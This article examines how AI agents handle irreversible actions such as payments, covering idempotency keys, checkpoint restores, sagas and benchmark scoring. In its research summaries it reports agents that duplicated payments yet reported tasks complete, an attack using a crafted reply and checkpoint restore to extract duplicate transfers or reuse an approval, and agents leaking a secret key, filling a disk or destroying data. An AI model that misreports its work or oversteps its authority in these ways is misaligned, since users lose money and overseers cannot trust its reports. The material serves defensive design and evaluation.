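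If every external effect waits for the commit, every loss from those effects will appear at the commit, even if the mistake began at an earlier step. The company therefore has to log the step at which the agent prepared each effect and the information the agent used.

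## Recovering when a commit fails or its outcome is unknown

Suppose the invoice agent sends the payment at step 50 and the connection drops before the bank replies. The request may never have reached the bank. The bank may have paid, but its reply was lost. Or the request may be in a queue, and the bank will pay in a few minutes. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases. If it pays again, the supplier may be paid twice, and if it does nothing, the supplier may not be paid at all.

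### Why looking first is not enough

The obvious response is to check the bank's records and resend the payment only if it isn't there. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this with nine recent models on tasks such as billing customers and sending emails. The tasks used six simulated services that failed in controlled ways, and a program counted every effect the services carried out.

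When an action took effect but the reply got lost, the six strongest models repeated it in only 0.5 per cent of runs, because they nearly always checked first whether it had worked. When the request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56 per cent of runs. The lookup found nothing, so the agent sent a second request, and both took effect. Agents duplicated actions less often when no lookup was available (13 per cent against about 30), because they usually asked a simulated operator instead of trusting an incomplete record. Across all tests, agents that had duplicated an effect reported the task as completed 90 per cent of the time.

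Li also proves that looking can't solve the problem by itself. Let $\lambda$ be the time before a completed payment appears in the records. Suppose the agent always finishes the job within a time $T$ if its first request was lost, which it can do only by sending a second one. Now suppose that the first request was not lost but takes effect after a delay $\delta$, where

$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

The agent sees exactly what it would have seen if the first request had been lost, so it sends a second request in this case too, and the supplier gets paid twice.

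Waiting helps if the service guarantees that every request settles within some time $\Delta$. The agent can then wait for $\Delta + \lambda$ and check the outcome once. In tests where requests took 90 seconds, allowing two minutes produced exactly one effect in 99 per cent of runs. When requests took anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours, allowing an hour produced exactly one effect in only 84 per cent of runs, and the average run lasted 50 simulated minutes.

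### Identifiers that make a retry safe

A better solution is an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the agent attaches to a request. The service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of acting again, so the agent can resend the request until it gets an answer.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, set out what happens in each case. The table applies their analysis to the payment.

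| What the agent does | First request was lost | First request is still on its way | Bank has paid, but the records don't show it yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends again with the same key | One payment | One payment | One payment |
| Sends again with a new key | One payment | Two payments | Two payments |
| Does not send again | No payment | One payment | One payment |

Their rule for a justified retry follows from the table. If $K$ means that a valid key protects the retry, and $W$ is the set of situations that fit what the agent has seen, a retry is justified when

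$$K \ \lor\ \forall w \in W:\ \mathrm{Terminal}(w) \land \mathrm{EffectFree}(w)$$

The rule allows a retry only if the key is valid or if, in every possible situation, the first attempt is over and had no effect. A retry that breaks this rule may still turn out well, but only by luck.

In Li's tests, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28 to 4 per cent when every service accepted keys. Agents retried delayed requests with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1".

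An agent can also pick the wrong key because of its label. Liu and colleagues gave three models a valid key and a useless one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the useless key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two related models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. All three ran with reasoning switched off, so the result may not hold for agents that reason before retrying.

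Ordinary software should therefore create the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and the time period in which the agent sends the request. If the agent rewords the payment reference, or retries just after a new period begins, the key changes and the bank may pay again. For the invoice agent, a key based on the supplier's record number and the invoice number would be more reliable, because neither changes when the agent rewrites its request.

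Whether a key prevents a second payment also depends on the service's rules. The simulated billing service in Li's tests followed the rules of the payment company Stripe and rejected a repeated key if the details of the request had changed, so an agent that altered the amount would get an error rather than a second payment. Services may also keep keys for a limited time, such as the 24 hours assumed in *RetryBench*. If the payment fails on Friday and a clerk restarts the agent on Monday, the old key may no longer protect the company from paying twice.

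### Payments repeated after a restore

Many agent systems save checkpoints, copies of the agent's state from which it can resume after a crash. If an agent makes a payment at step 50 and is then restored to an earlier checkpoint, it has no record of the payment and may repeat it.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers 500 dollars to Bob, using a random reference number. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, whose malformed reply crashes the agent. The software restores the last checkpoint, and the agent makes the transfer again with a new random reference. The bank treats it as a new transaction, so Bob receives 1,000 dollars in total. He can repeat this as often as the system restarts.

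When Zheng and colleagues tested Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B, the agent made a duplicate commit in all ten trials with a restore from a checkpoint and in none of the ten without one. The simulated bank checked for repeated references, but that check works only if the sender repeats its request exactly. The trials were few, and placing checkpoints just before the irreversible action made duplicates likely. Still, the researchers found reports of repeated tool calls or related problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

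A restore can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. In one example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent carries it out. An employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The second deletion went through in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals. The record of what an approval has been used for therefore has to be kept outside the agent's checkpoint.

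ACRFence, the proposed defence, keeps a similar record of irreversible tool calls. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with this record, ignoring details such as reference numbers and times. If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the earlier result without running the call again. If the recipient or another important detail has changed, ACRFence blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work.

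Zheng and colleagues did not build or test ACRFence, and the comparison could mistake two different requests for the same one or fail to recognize a repeat. For example, two monthly payments of the same amount to the same supplier might look like one payment. The invoice number would separate them, which is another reason for software to include it in every request. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) tests how five frameworks behave after a restore and provides a repair of the same general kind.

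The software should write to the record both before it sends the payment and after the bank replies. If it writes only afterward, a crash between the payment and the entry leaves no trace of the payment. But an entry that reads "payment sent, no reply" shows only that the money may have moved, so someone still has to find out whether it did.

### What counts as proof

In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat recovery as dependent on what each service guarantees. The table applies their distinctions to the payment.

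| Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| The bank replies "request received" | The bank has the request, but may not have paid |
| The bank gives a final confirmation for this request | The bank has paid |
| A lookup shows no payment | Nothing yet, because the records may lag or the request may be on its way |
| A lookup shows no payment after the guaranteed processing time and any delay in the records | The bank has not paid and will not do so later |

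Even a final confirmation doesn't prove that the supplier still has the money, since the bank may have reversed the payment afterwards.

Their recovery system starts with a list of every situation that could explain the timeout, including what each service might do next. It then works as follows:

1. It considers five kinds of action: looking something up, sending a request, waiting, compensating for an earlier step, or handing the case to a person.
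2. It tests each action against every situation on the list and rejects the action if it could add a violation, such as a duplicate payment, in any of them. A situation counts even if it is very unlikely.
3. From the remaining actions, a planner chooses the one with the best chance of a provably complete task. It breaks ties by progress on the task and then by cost.
4. The system carries out that one action and removes every situation that doesn't fit the result.
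5. It repeats these steps until the task is complete in every remaining situation, even after all pending requests have taken effect. If it can't get there, it reports the outcome as unresolved or hands over the case.

The fourth step is the core of the method. If $B_t$ is the list at time $t$, $a_t$ the action and $o_{t+1}$ the result, the new list is

$$B_{t+1} = \{\, f(s, a_t) : s \in B_t,\ \mathrm{obs}(s, a_t) = o_{t+1} \,\}$$

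where $f$ gives the situation after the action and obs gives the result the agent would see. For the invoice agent, a lookup that finds no payment removes "the bank has paid and the records are current" but keeps "the request is still on its way". Waiting until the guaranteed time has passed and looking again removes that one too.

Zhu and colleagues first ran the system without a language model on 37 artificial cases. It completed 28 safely, with proof that it had done so. Three simpler sets of rules, using the same safety check, also completed 28. The planner paid 2 per cent less in fees than one set of rules, but took about 9.5 seconds in total to choose its actions, compared with 0.14 seconds. A builder could therefore start with the simpler rules, such as checking and waiting before resending anything.

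In two further cases, the task reached its goal but did not count as a safe completion. In one, the effect had occurred but no available evidence could confirm it. In the other, the effect occurred after its authorisation had expired.

The second experiment tested whether the planner's advice helps a language model. Two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, each handled 29 cases with the advice and again with only the evidence. Together they completed 30 of 58 cases with the advice and nine without it. The safety check blocked 123 of the 272 actions they proposed with the advice and 317 of the 399 they proposed without it. These models should not have been in charge of recovery on their own. The experiment doesn't show that the planning itself helped, because advice from the simpler rules might have worked just as well.

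Both experiments also gave the system a complete list of possible delays and outcomes, which a real bank is unlikely to supply. If the list leaves out what happened, the safety check can approve a duplicate, and the system will detect the omission only if a later result contradicts the list.

### Sagas

Even after an agent learns which steps took effect, it may be unable to finish the rest. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed a way to handle this in databases, where a long transaction can hold up shorter ones by reserving the data it uses. The long transaction is split into a sequence of short ones, and other work can run between them. The database then guarantees that either all the short transactions succeed or compensating transactions make up for the ones that had already completed.

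If $T_i$ is a step and $C_i$ its compensation, a saga that fails at step $j$ runs

$$T_1,\ T_2,\ \ldots,\ T_{j-1},\ C_{j-1},\ \ldots,\ C_2,\ C_1$$

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. An agent that books a flight and then an airport transfer should cancel the transfer first, while it still has the flight details the transfer company may ask for.

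Unlike two-phase commit, a saga needs no promises in advance, so an agent can use it with ordinary services. But other people can see and act on each step before the saga has finished. arc42's *saga pattern*, a reference page on software design, recommends separating the steps that have a compensation from a *pivot*, the step after which the saga must go forward. The system should be able to retry every step after the pivot until it succeeds. The invoice agent could reserve the amount in the company's budget, which it can release again, then make the payment as the pivot, and only then update the accounts. If the update fails, the agent retries it without repeating or reversing the payment.

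### SagaLLM and Robust Agent Compensation

Classic sagas have a fixed list of steps, whereas an agent decides its steps as it goes. In *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), a language model plans the whole task, and the system pairs each step with a compensation. The system stores the steps, their results and the links between them outside the model's context, and separate agents check the plan. After a failure, the system runs the compensations for the affected part and replans it.

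Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four scheduling problems and reported the results case by case, without success rates. In one, friends were collecting each other from an airport before a wedding when an accident slowed traffic. DeepSeek R1, working alone, made a new plan that sent one of them to the airport at 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM kept a record of where everyone was. This is evidence that an outside record helps with replanning, but none of the problems required the system to cancel a real booking or recover money.

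*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) leaves planning to an ordinary agent and puts recovery in a separate program, which logs every tool call. When a call fails, the program retries it if the fault looks temporary, then queries a model for an alternative tool. If that fails too, the program compensates for all completed calls in reverse order and reports this to the agent. The builder or the tool's maker can specify the compensations. If neither has, a language model searches for them, as it did in most of the tests.

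On five planning tasks from the same benchmark, RAC used 9,000 to 33,000 tokens per task and SagaLLM used 52,000 to 250,000. But a plain agent with no recovery system also solved all five, so they are a weak test of recovery. Perera and colleagues therefore added three tasks with failures that the instructions did not mention. Each system tried each task three times.

| Failure | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
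|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| A machine breaks down for good | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The third task most resembles a real saga because the agent has to cancel the first two flights. RAC recorded 15 compensations on it, although a single clean attempt needs only two. None of the four systems succeeded on this task when GPT-5.4, a stronger model, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash.

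Three attempts per task are too few to rank the systems. RAC's developers also had to repair SagaLLM's published code before it would run, so some of its failures may not be due to SagaLLM itself. They report two different results for RAC with the same model on one of the easier tasks, three successes out of three in one table and one out of three in another. The lower token use is more convincing than the difference in success, since replanning everything after each unexpected event is bound to use many tokens.

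RAC also has two weaknesses at commit points. First, it marks a call that returns an error as failed and retries it if the fault looks temporary. A timeout would usually look temporary, so RAC could repeat a payment that had gone through. In Li's tests, automatic retries of this kind cut the share of runs with exactly the right effects from 72 to 50 per cent. Second, if RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Its developers chose this so that harmless tools would not cause errors, but it means that RAC treats sending an email the same way as printing a line of text. Builders who use RAC should list the irreversible tools separately and have the program stop and report them.

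### What compensation leaves behind

A compensation can itself fail or time out. If a refund request gets no answer, the agent has to check whether the refund happened before it asks again. RAC's published procedure stops the rollback and reports an error when a compensation fails, which leaves the earlier steps in place. A compensation can also be a commit point. For example, if the agent cancels a room, it may not be able to book that room again.

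Suppose an agent arranges a business trip. It books a flight for 600 euros and a hotel for 400, emails the client the arrival time, and requests a rental car for 200. The connection drops during the last request. The car firm doesn't accept idempotency keys, but it guarantees that every request settles within ten minutes and appears in its records at once.

- **The car.** The first lookup shows no booking, which proves nothing. After ten minutes the agent looks again, still finds none, and can safely send a new request. The firm replies that it has no cars left. The agent finds no alternative, and the traveller agrees to cancel the trip.
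- **The email.** The agent writes to the client that the visit is off. The client has already read the first message and paid 70 euros for a meeting room that it can't cancel.
- **The hotel.** The cancellation request times out. The hotel accepts keys, so the agent repeats the request with the same key and receives 340 euros, the price less a fee of 60.
- **The flight.** The airline refunds 510 euros and keeps 90.

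Every recovery step worked, but the company still lost 150 euros and the client lost 70. If the car firm had not guaranteed a processing time, a late booking could have added another 200 euros, and the agent would have had to ask a person to phone the firm. If the agent had requested the car first, it would have learned that none were available before it paid for anything or wrote to the client.

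## Scoring evaluations so that the end of the task counts

In the cancelled trip, the agent made two of its three bookings, and the company lost 150 euros and got no trip. A benchmark that gave equal credit for each booking would score that run at 67 per cent. The usual complaint about evaluations of agents is that they give credit for the many steps leading up to an action and barely lower the score when the action itself is wrong. Whether the complaint is fair depends on how a benchmark scores a run.

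### Checkpoints, final states and judges

Partial credit scores an agent by the share of intermediate checkpoints it reaches, even if it never completes the task. *AgentBoard* (2024) describes itself as the first benchmark to propose such a "progress rate" for language-model agents. *The Agent's First Day* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated workplace, still uses the simplest version, dividing the checkpoints passed by the checkpoints available and averaging the result over tasks.

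Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, reserve half of the score for finishing. Their benchmark has 175 tasks in a simulated software company, and each run scores

$$S_{\text{partial}} = 0.5 \cdot \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \cdot S_{\text{full}}$$

where $S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3 per cent of the tasks and scored 39.3 per cent. By the formula, it earned about 48 per cent of the points on an average task, and about a quarter of them on the tasks it failed.

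Other benchmarks give no credit for partial progress. A run on AppWorld scores 100 if every test of the final state passes and 0 otherwise, according to *AgentTime* (2026), a study of how well agents estimate their own running time. Tau2-bench also scores the final state.

A third approach is to have a model read the record of the agent's run. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to score agents that shop, make bookings and apply for jobs on 144 real websites. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares each run with a person's run of the same task and marks it as a pass or a fail.

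### One wrong payment under four rules

Suppose the invoice task has ten equally weighted checkpoints, nine for the checking and one for the payment. An agent passes the first nine every time and then always pays the wrong supplier.

Some scoring rules also give partial credit within a checkpoint. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents that have to organise what they find, reports one such measure alongside three others. If the payment checkpoint covers five details (amount, currency, date, invoice number and account) and only the account is wrong, the agent gets four fifths of the credit for that checkpoint. The table compares this agent with one that does the same nine checks and then stops to ask a clerk which account is right.

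| Rule | Pays the wrong supplier | Stops and asks |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for each correct detail, averaged over checkpoints | 98% | 90% |
| Share of checkpoints passed | 90% | 90% |
| Half for points, half for finishing | 45% | 45% |
| Every checkpoint must pass | 0% | 0% |

The payment counts for little in the first two rows because it is one checkpoint out of ten, not because of its position. A designer who gave the payment nine tenths of the points would score the same run at 10 per cent. So the complaint holds for benchmarks that split the preparation into many checkpoints and the action into one, which is easy to do because preparation has more parts.

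The second column shows a worse problem. None of the four rules scores the agent that asks higher than the agent that sends money to the wrong firm, and the most generous rule scores it lower. Making the rule stricter doesn't help, because both agents score zero under a strict rule.

For tasks that depend on a final file, *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) also gives the agent credit for earlier checkpoints that its log doesn't confirm, provided the file is right. This is reasonable for a spreadsheet that nobody could produce without reading the inputs, but it would be a bad rule for the invoice agent, which can pay a valid invoice correctly without opening any delivery notes.

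### What partial credit is good for

The best case for partial credit comes from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and the evaluator tests them all on the final state, in no fixed order. Pass-or-fail scoring would give zero both to an agent that does nothing and to one that does most of the work but misses a final verification. No model in the comparison completed any task in the longest group, so a pass rate could not have shown which model was closer. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) also argues that final-state success allows reproducible comparison but reveals little about progress.

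But partial scores can also hide differences in how often agents finish tasks. In June 2026, the best agent on *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8 per cent and GPT-5.5 had 49.5 per cent, but Opus completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 only 13.0 per cent. Opus wrote about six times as much text, and this extra computation mostly went into finishing tasks, which barely raises the partial score.

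Several agents have both figures. The last column, calculated from those two figures, gives the average score on the tasks an agent did not complete.

| Agent | Partial score | Tasks completed | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | 43% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 53.3% | 21.2% | 41% |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | 62% |

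The Qwen figures come from its developers' paper, *Qwen-CUA* (2026), and the last two rows come from Steel.dev, a website that collects benchmark results. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on modified tasks with modified grading, so the table shouldn't be read as a ranking. It does show that an agent's partial score is a poor guide to its completion rate. Sai's partial score is almost 20 points higher than Qwen's, but its completion rate is only seven points higher.

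Developers often publish only the more flattering partial score. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a partial score of 72.6 per cent on a subset of the tasks but no completion rate, which in principle could be anywhere from 0 to 72.6 per cent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page also reports a partial score, 89.3 per cent on the newer OSWorld 2.1. Among websites that compare models, the research group Epoch AI charts full completion, while Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* page ranks by partial score because completion rates were so low. That reason is becoming weaker, since completion rates can distinguish between agents again once they complete two tasks in five.

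### What a pass can hide

A test of the final state covers only what its designer thought to check. In one *OSWorld 2.0* run, an agent pushed a project to a code-hosting site along with a secret key left in one of its files. In another, an agent saw that it had about 398 megabytes of free disk space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which filled the disk. The benchmark checks for such side effects on a subset of its tasks and reports them separately. Earlier examples include the runs that counted as solved although the agent had destroyed data, and the attempted 5-million-dollar transfer that left no trace because the bank rejected it.

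Pass-or-fail tests also fail agents that did the job. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two models labelled every run, and two groups of people labelled 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. In 16 runs the checker had rejected a completed task, and in seven the task itself was broken, so 15.3 per cent of the verdicts were wrong. WebArena, a set of copied websites, wrongly rejected five of 23 runs. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so they couldn't measure how many passes were wrong, and wrong passes matter more to someone about to trust an agent with payments.

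A judge that reads the whole run could notice harm along the way, though a confident closing message can mislead it. A high rate of agreement with a human reviewer can also hide disagreement about which runs passed. Zhang and colleagues report that their judge agreed with a human reviewer on 93.5 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85.0 per cent of GPT-5.4's. For GPT-5.4, the judge passed 10 of 153 runs, the reviewer passed 13, and they disagreed on 23. Since 10 and 13 add up to 23, they did not agree on a single pass, and the 85.0 per cent consists entirely of runs that both failed. For Sonnet, the same arithmetic shows that they agreed on 47 passes.

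### How benchmarks on live websites treat the last step

A test on a real shopping site can't let the agent place real orders. Benchmark designers have found four ways around this, and each one leaves something out.

| Treatment of the last step | Examples | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Use only tasks that look things up | WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web, EconWebArena | Every error at a commit point |
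| End the task just before it | A hotel booking in OSWorld 2.0 | Whether the agent would submit the right details |
| Block the final request and inspect it | ClawBench | What the agent does after the action takes effect |
| Use copies of websites | WebArena, TheAgentCompany, most of OSWorld 2.0 | Bot checks and changes on real sites |

The first row follows Zhang and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks. One of those benchmarks, Online-Mind2Web, covers 136 popular websites. Princeton researchers run a leaderboard for it, but according to their page, *Online Mind2Web*, they have stopped adding new models while they work on measuring reliability. In the hotel task, which Steel.dev quotes, the agent must select a suite and stop before the user enters personal information. That task runs on a copied site, so the designers could have let the booking go through.

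ClawBench comes closest to testing a real commit. For each of its 153 tasks, a person does the task and marks the web request that would make it final. When an agent sends that request, the software saves the contents and blocks it. The block worked in every human run. Zhang and colleagues leave out tasks for which one blocked request would not be enough, such as payments without a safe place to intercept them and workflows with several irreversible changes in a row. This would exclude a task in which an invoice agent deletes a delivery note at step 20 and pays at step 50.

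An agent can pass without reaching the last step if something blocks it at a permitted point after it has done all the earlier work. The eight models passed a total of 215 of 1,224 runs, but only 111 runs triggered the interception, so at least 104 of the passes, nearly half, came from runs with no intercepted final request to inspect.

A newer version, TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard, first checks whether the final request went to the right place in the right form, and then has a model judge whether its contents were what the user wanted. The one run listed, on 130 tasks, reached the final request in 63 and satisfied the judge in 24. So 39 of the 63 final requests, or 62 per cent, failed the check of their contents. Builders need to know the error rate at the commit point, and this figure is close to that, although it describes one model and depends on one judge. The leaderboard sorts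 agents by the first number, which rewards an agent for reaching the final request even when its contents are wrong.

A low pass rate on such a benchmark is a poor measure of danger. The best of the eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 33.3 per cent of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues read 26 of its failures and found that bot checks blocked eight, seven ended just before submission, four involved the wrong product, and the rest had other causes. Stopping before submission wastes some of the user's time, while ordering the wrong product costs money, but each counts as one failure. The early stops weren't necessarily caution, since one run ended while the agent was typing a street address.

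Copies of websites seem better than live sites for measuring errors at commit points. On a copy, the evaluator can let an order go through, check the shop's records afterwards, and deliberately block the site's reply to see whether the agent orders twice. Live sites are better for testing whether the agent can reach the order at all.

### Recovery is almost never scored

Few benchmarks let an action take effect, and fewer still test whether an agent can undo one. *Always-On Agents* classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and state, and found that 27 (6 per cent) offer rollback, counting several kinds together. None of the 435 reports how often recovery succeeded after something went wrong, or what it cost. The survey also compared 12 benchmarks on six demands, including real actions with side effects and recovery from bad memory, and found that none scored recovery.

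The collection covers only part of the field. But the search targeted work on rollback, permissions and deletion, so if anything it should have found more of that work than a neutral search would.

They also found no benchmark that scores how an agent rolls back a tool's effects after the authority for them has lapsed. Suppose a manager lets the invoice agent book couriers until Tuesday. It books one on Monday, and on Wednesday somebody notices that the address is wrong. The agent still has the tool to cancel the booking, but no longer has permission to use it. A test would record whether it cancels anyway, does nothing, or takes the case to someone with the authority. *Always-On Agents* proposes a protocol with fixed checks for such cases, such as whether an action is currently permitted and whether a retry repeats an irreversible effect. So far, the protocol has been tried only in a small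 pilot.

### How many clean payments are enough

Suppose a benchmark does record every payment and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $p$ and errors are independent, the chance of $n$ clean payments in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would occur only one time in 20:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

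Showing that an agent pays wrongly less than 0.1 per cent of the time therefore takes about 3,000 clean payments. A benchmark of 500 tasks with one commit each can show only that the rate is below 0.6 per cent. For payments of 5,000 dollars, that still allows an average loss of 30 dollars per payment. (Atomix's 500 clean trials gave a bound of 0.74 per cent because that figure comes from a stricter, two-sided interval.)

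Current benchmarks are much smaller than this. With one commit in each of its 108 tasks, *OSWorld 2.0* could at best show that the rate is below 2.8 per cent. The same rule applies to evaluators' own tools. ClawBench's interceptor caught the final request in all 153 human runs, but its true miss rate on such runs could still be as high as 2 per cent. Agents may also take routes that no person tried.

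One wrong payment in the record raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the evaluator needs about 4,700 payments to bring it below 0.1 per cent.

Repeating the same tasks is no substitute for adding different ones. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 has two suppliers with nearly identical names, and the agent always gets such invoices wrong. A set of 500 invoices has a 61 per cent chance of containing none of them. Running that set six times produces 3,000 payments but leaves the chance at 61 per cent. With 3,000 different invoices, it falls to 5 per cent.

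A company can collect this evidence before it lets the agent make payments. The agent prepares each payment while the clerks go on paying invoices as usual, and software compares the two. At 60 invoices a day, comparing 3,000 takes 50 working days. Someone has to look into every mismatch, because the clerks will be wrong in some of them. Testing the agent on invoices chosen to be difficult would reveal faults sooner, but it would not measure the agent's error rate on ordinary ones. The company has to start the count again for each new version of the model.

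### A scoring scheme

An evaluation for an agent that pays, sends or deletes should report at least these five figures:

1. The error rate per commit point, which is the number of wrong commits divided by the number attempted. Attempts that a bank or a test system blocks count too. Payments, messages and deletions each need their own rate.
2. The loss from each wrong commit, $s(1-r)+k$, where $s$ is the damage, $r$ is the share that someone can recover and $k$ is the cost of recovering it. For the 600-euro flight with a refund of 510, the loss is 90 euros plus the time it took to cancel.
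3. Unintended changes, found by comparing the environment before and after the run. The log of tool calls has to supply the rest, since a disclosure may change nothing in the environment.
4. Needless stops, as a share of the cases in which the agent had everything it needed to act.
5. The share of cases in which the agent succeeds on every one of several repeats.

The last figure is much stricter than an average, since an agent that passes a test once may well fail it the next time. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) proposes the opposite measure, the agent's best progress over several attempts. This helps show what an agent can do, but a company can't choose its best attempt after a payment has gone out. The report can also include partial credit to help developers see where runs fail, as long as nobody adds it to the other figures.

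Here is how the scheme might work for two invoice agents, each tested on 900 valid invoices and 100 that should not be paid.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid invoices paid correctly | 882 | 798 |
| Valid invoices paid to the wrong account | 8 | 2 |
| Valid invoices needlessly stopped | 10 | 100 |
| Bad invoices paid | 12 | 2 |
| All cases handled correctly | 97.0% | 89.6% |
| Wrong payments, as a share of payments made | 2.2% | 0.5% |

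A scores much higher than B on an ordinary pass rate. But if each payment is $5,000, half of each mistaken payment is recovered, and each needless stop costs $20, then A's errors cost $50,200 and B's cost $12,000.

One objection is that the weights are arbitrary. If the invoices were for 20 dollars each, A would cost 400 dollars and B 2,040, so the choice of weights determines which one scores better. Choosing weights is harder when the harm has no price. Nobody can say how many deleted emails equal one leaked bank account number, and a formula that implies a precise answer will mislead people.

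The objection is correct, but it applies to every score that combines different things. Counting ten checkpoints equally is a choice of weights, and so is reserving half the score for finishing the task, as TheAgentCompany does. The best answer is to publish the parts separately and let readers apply their own costs. Readers can calculate from the table that B is the better agent for a company that loses more than 112.50 dollars on an average wrong payment, and that A is better for one that loses less. Evaluators can report harms without a price as counts, sorted by severity and by whether anyone can undo them.

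Separate figures don't rank the agents, and people who run leaderboards will want a ranking. If a leaderboard for agents that pay invoices has to sort by one column, the upper bound on the error rate per commit is a better choice than the partial score, because an agent can't improve that bound by doing more of the preparation. An agent can still improve it by paying only the easiest invoices, so the next column should show needless stops.
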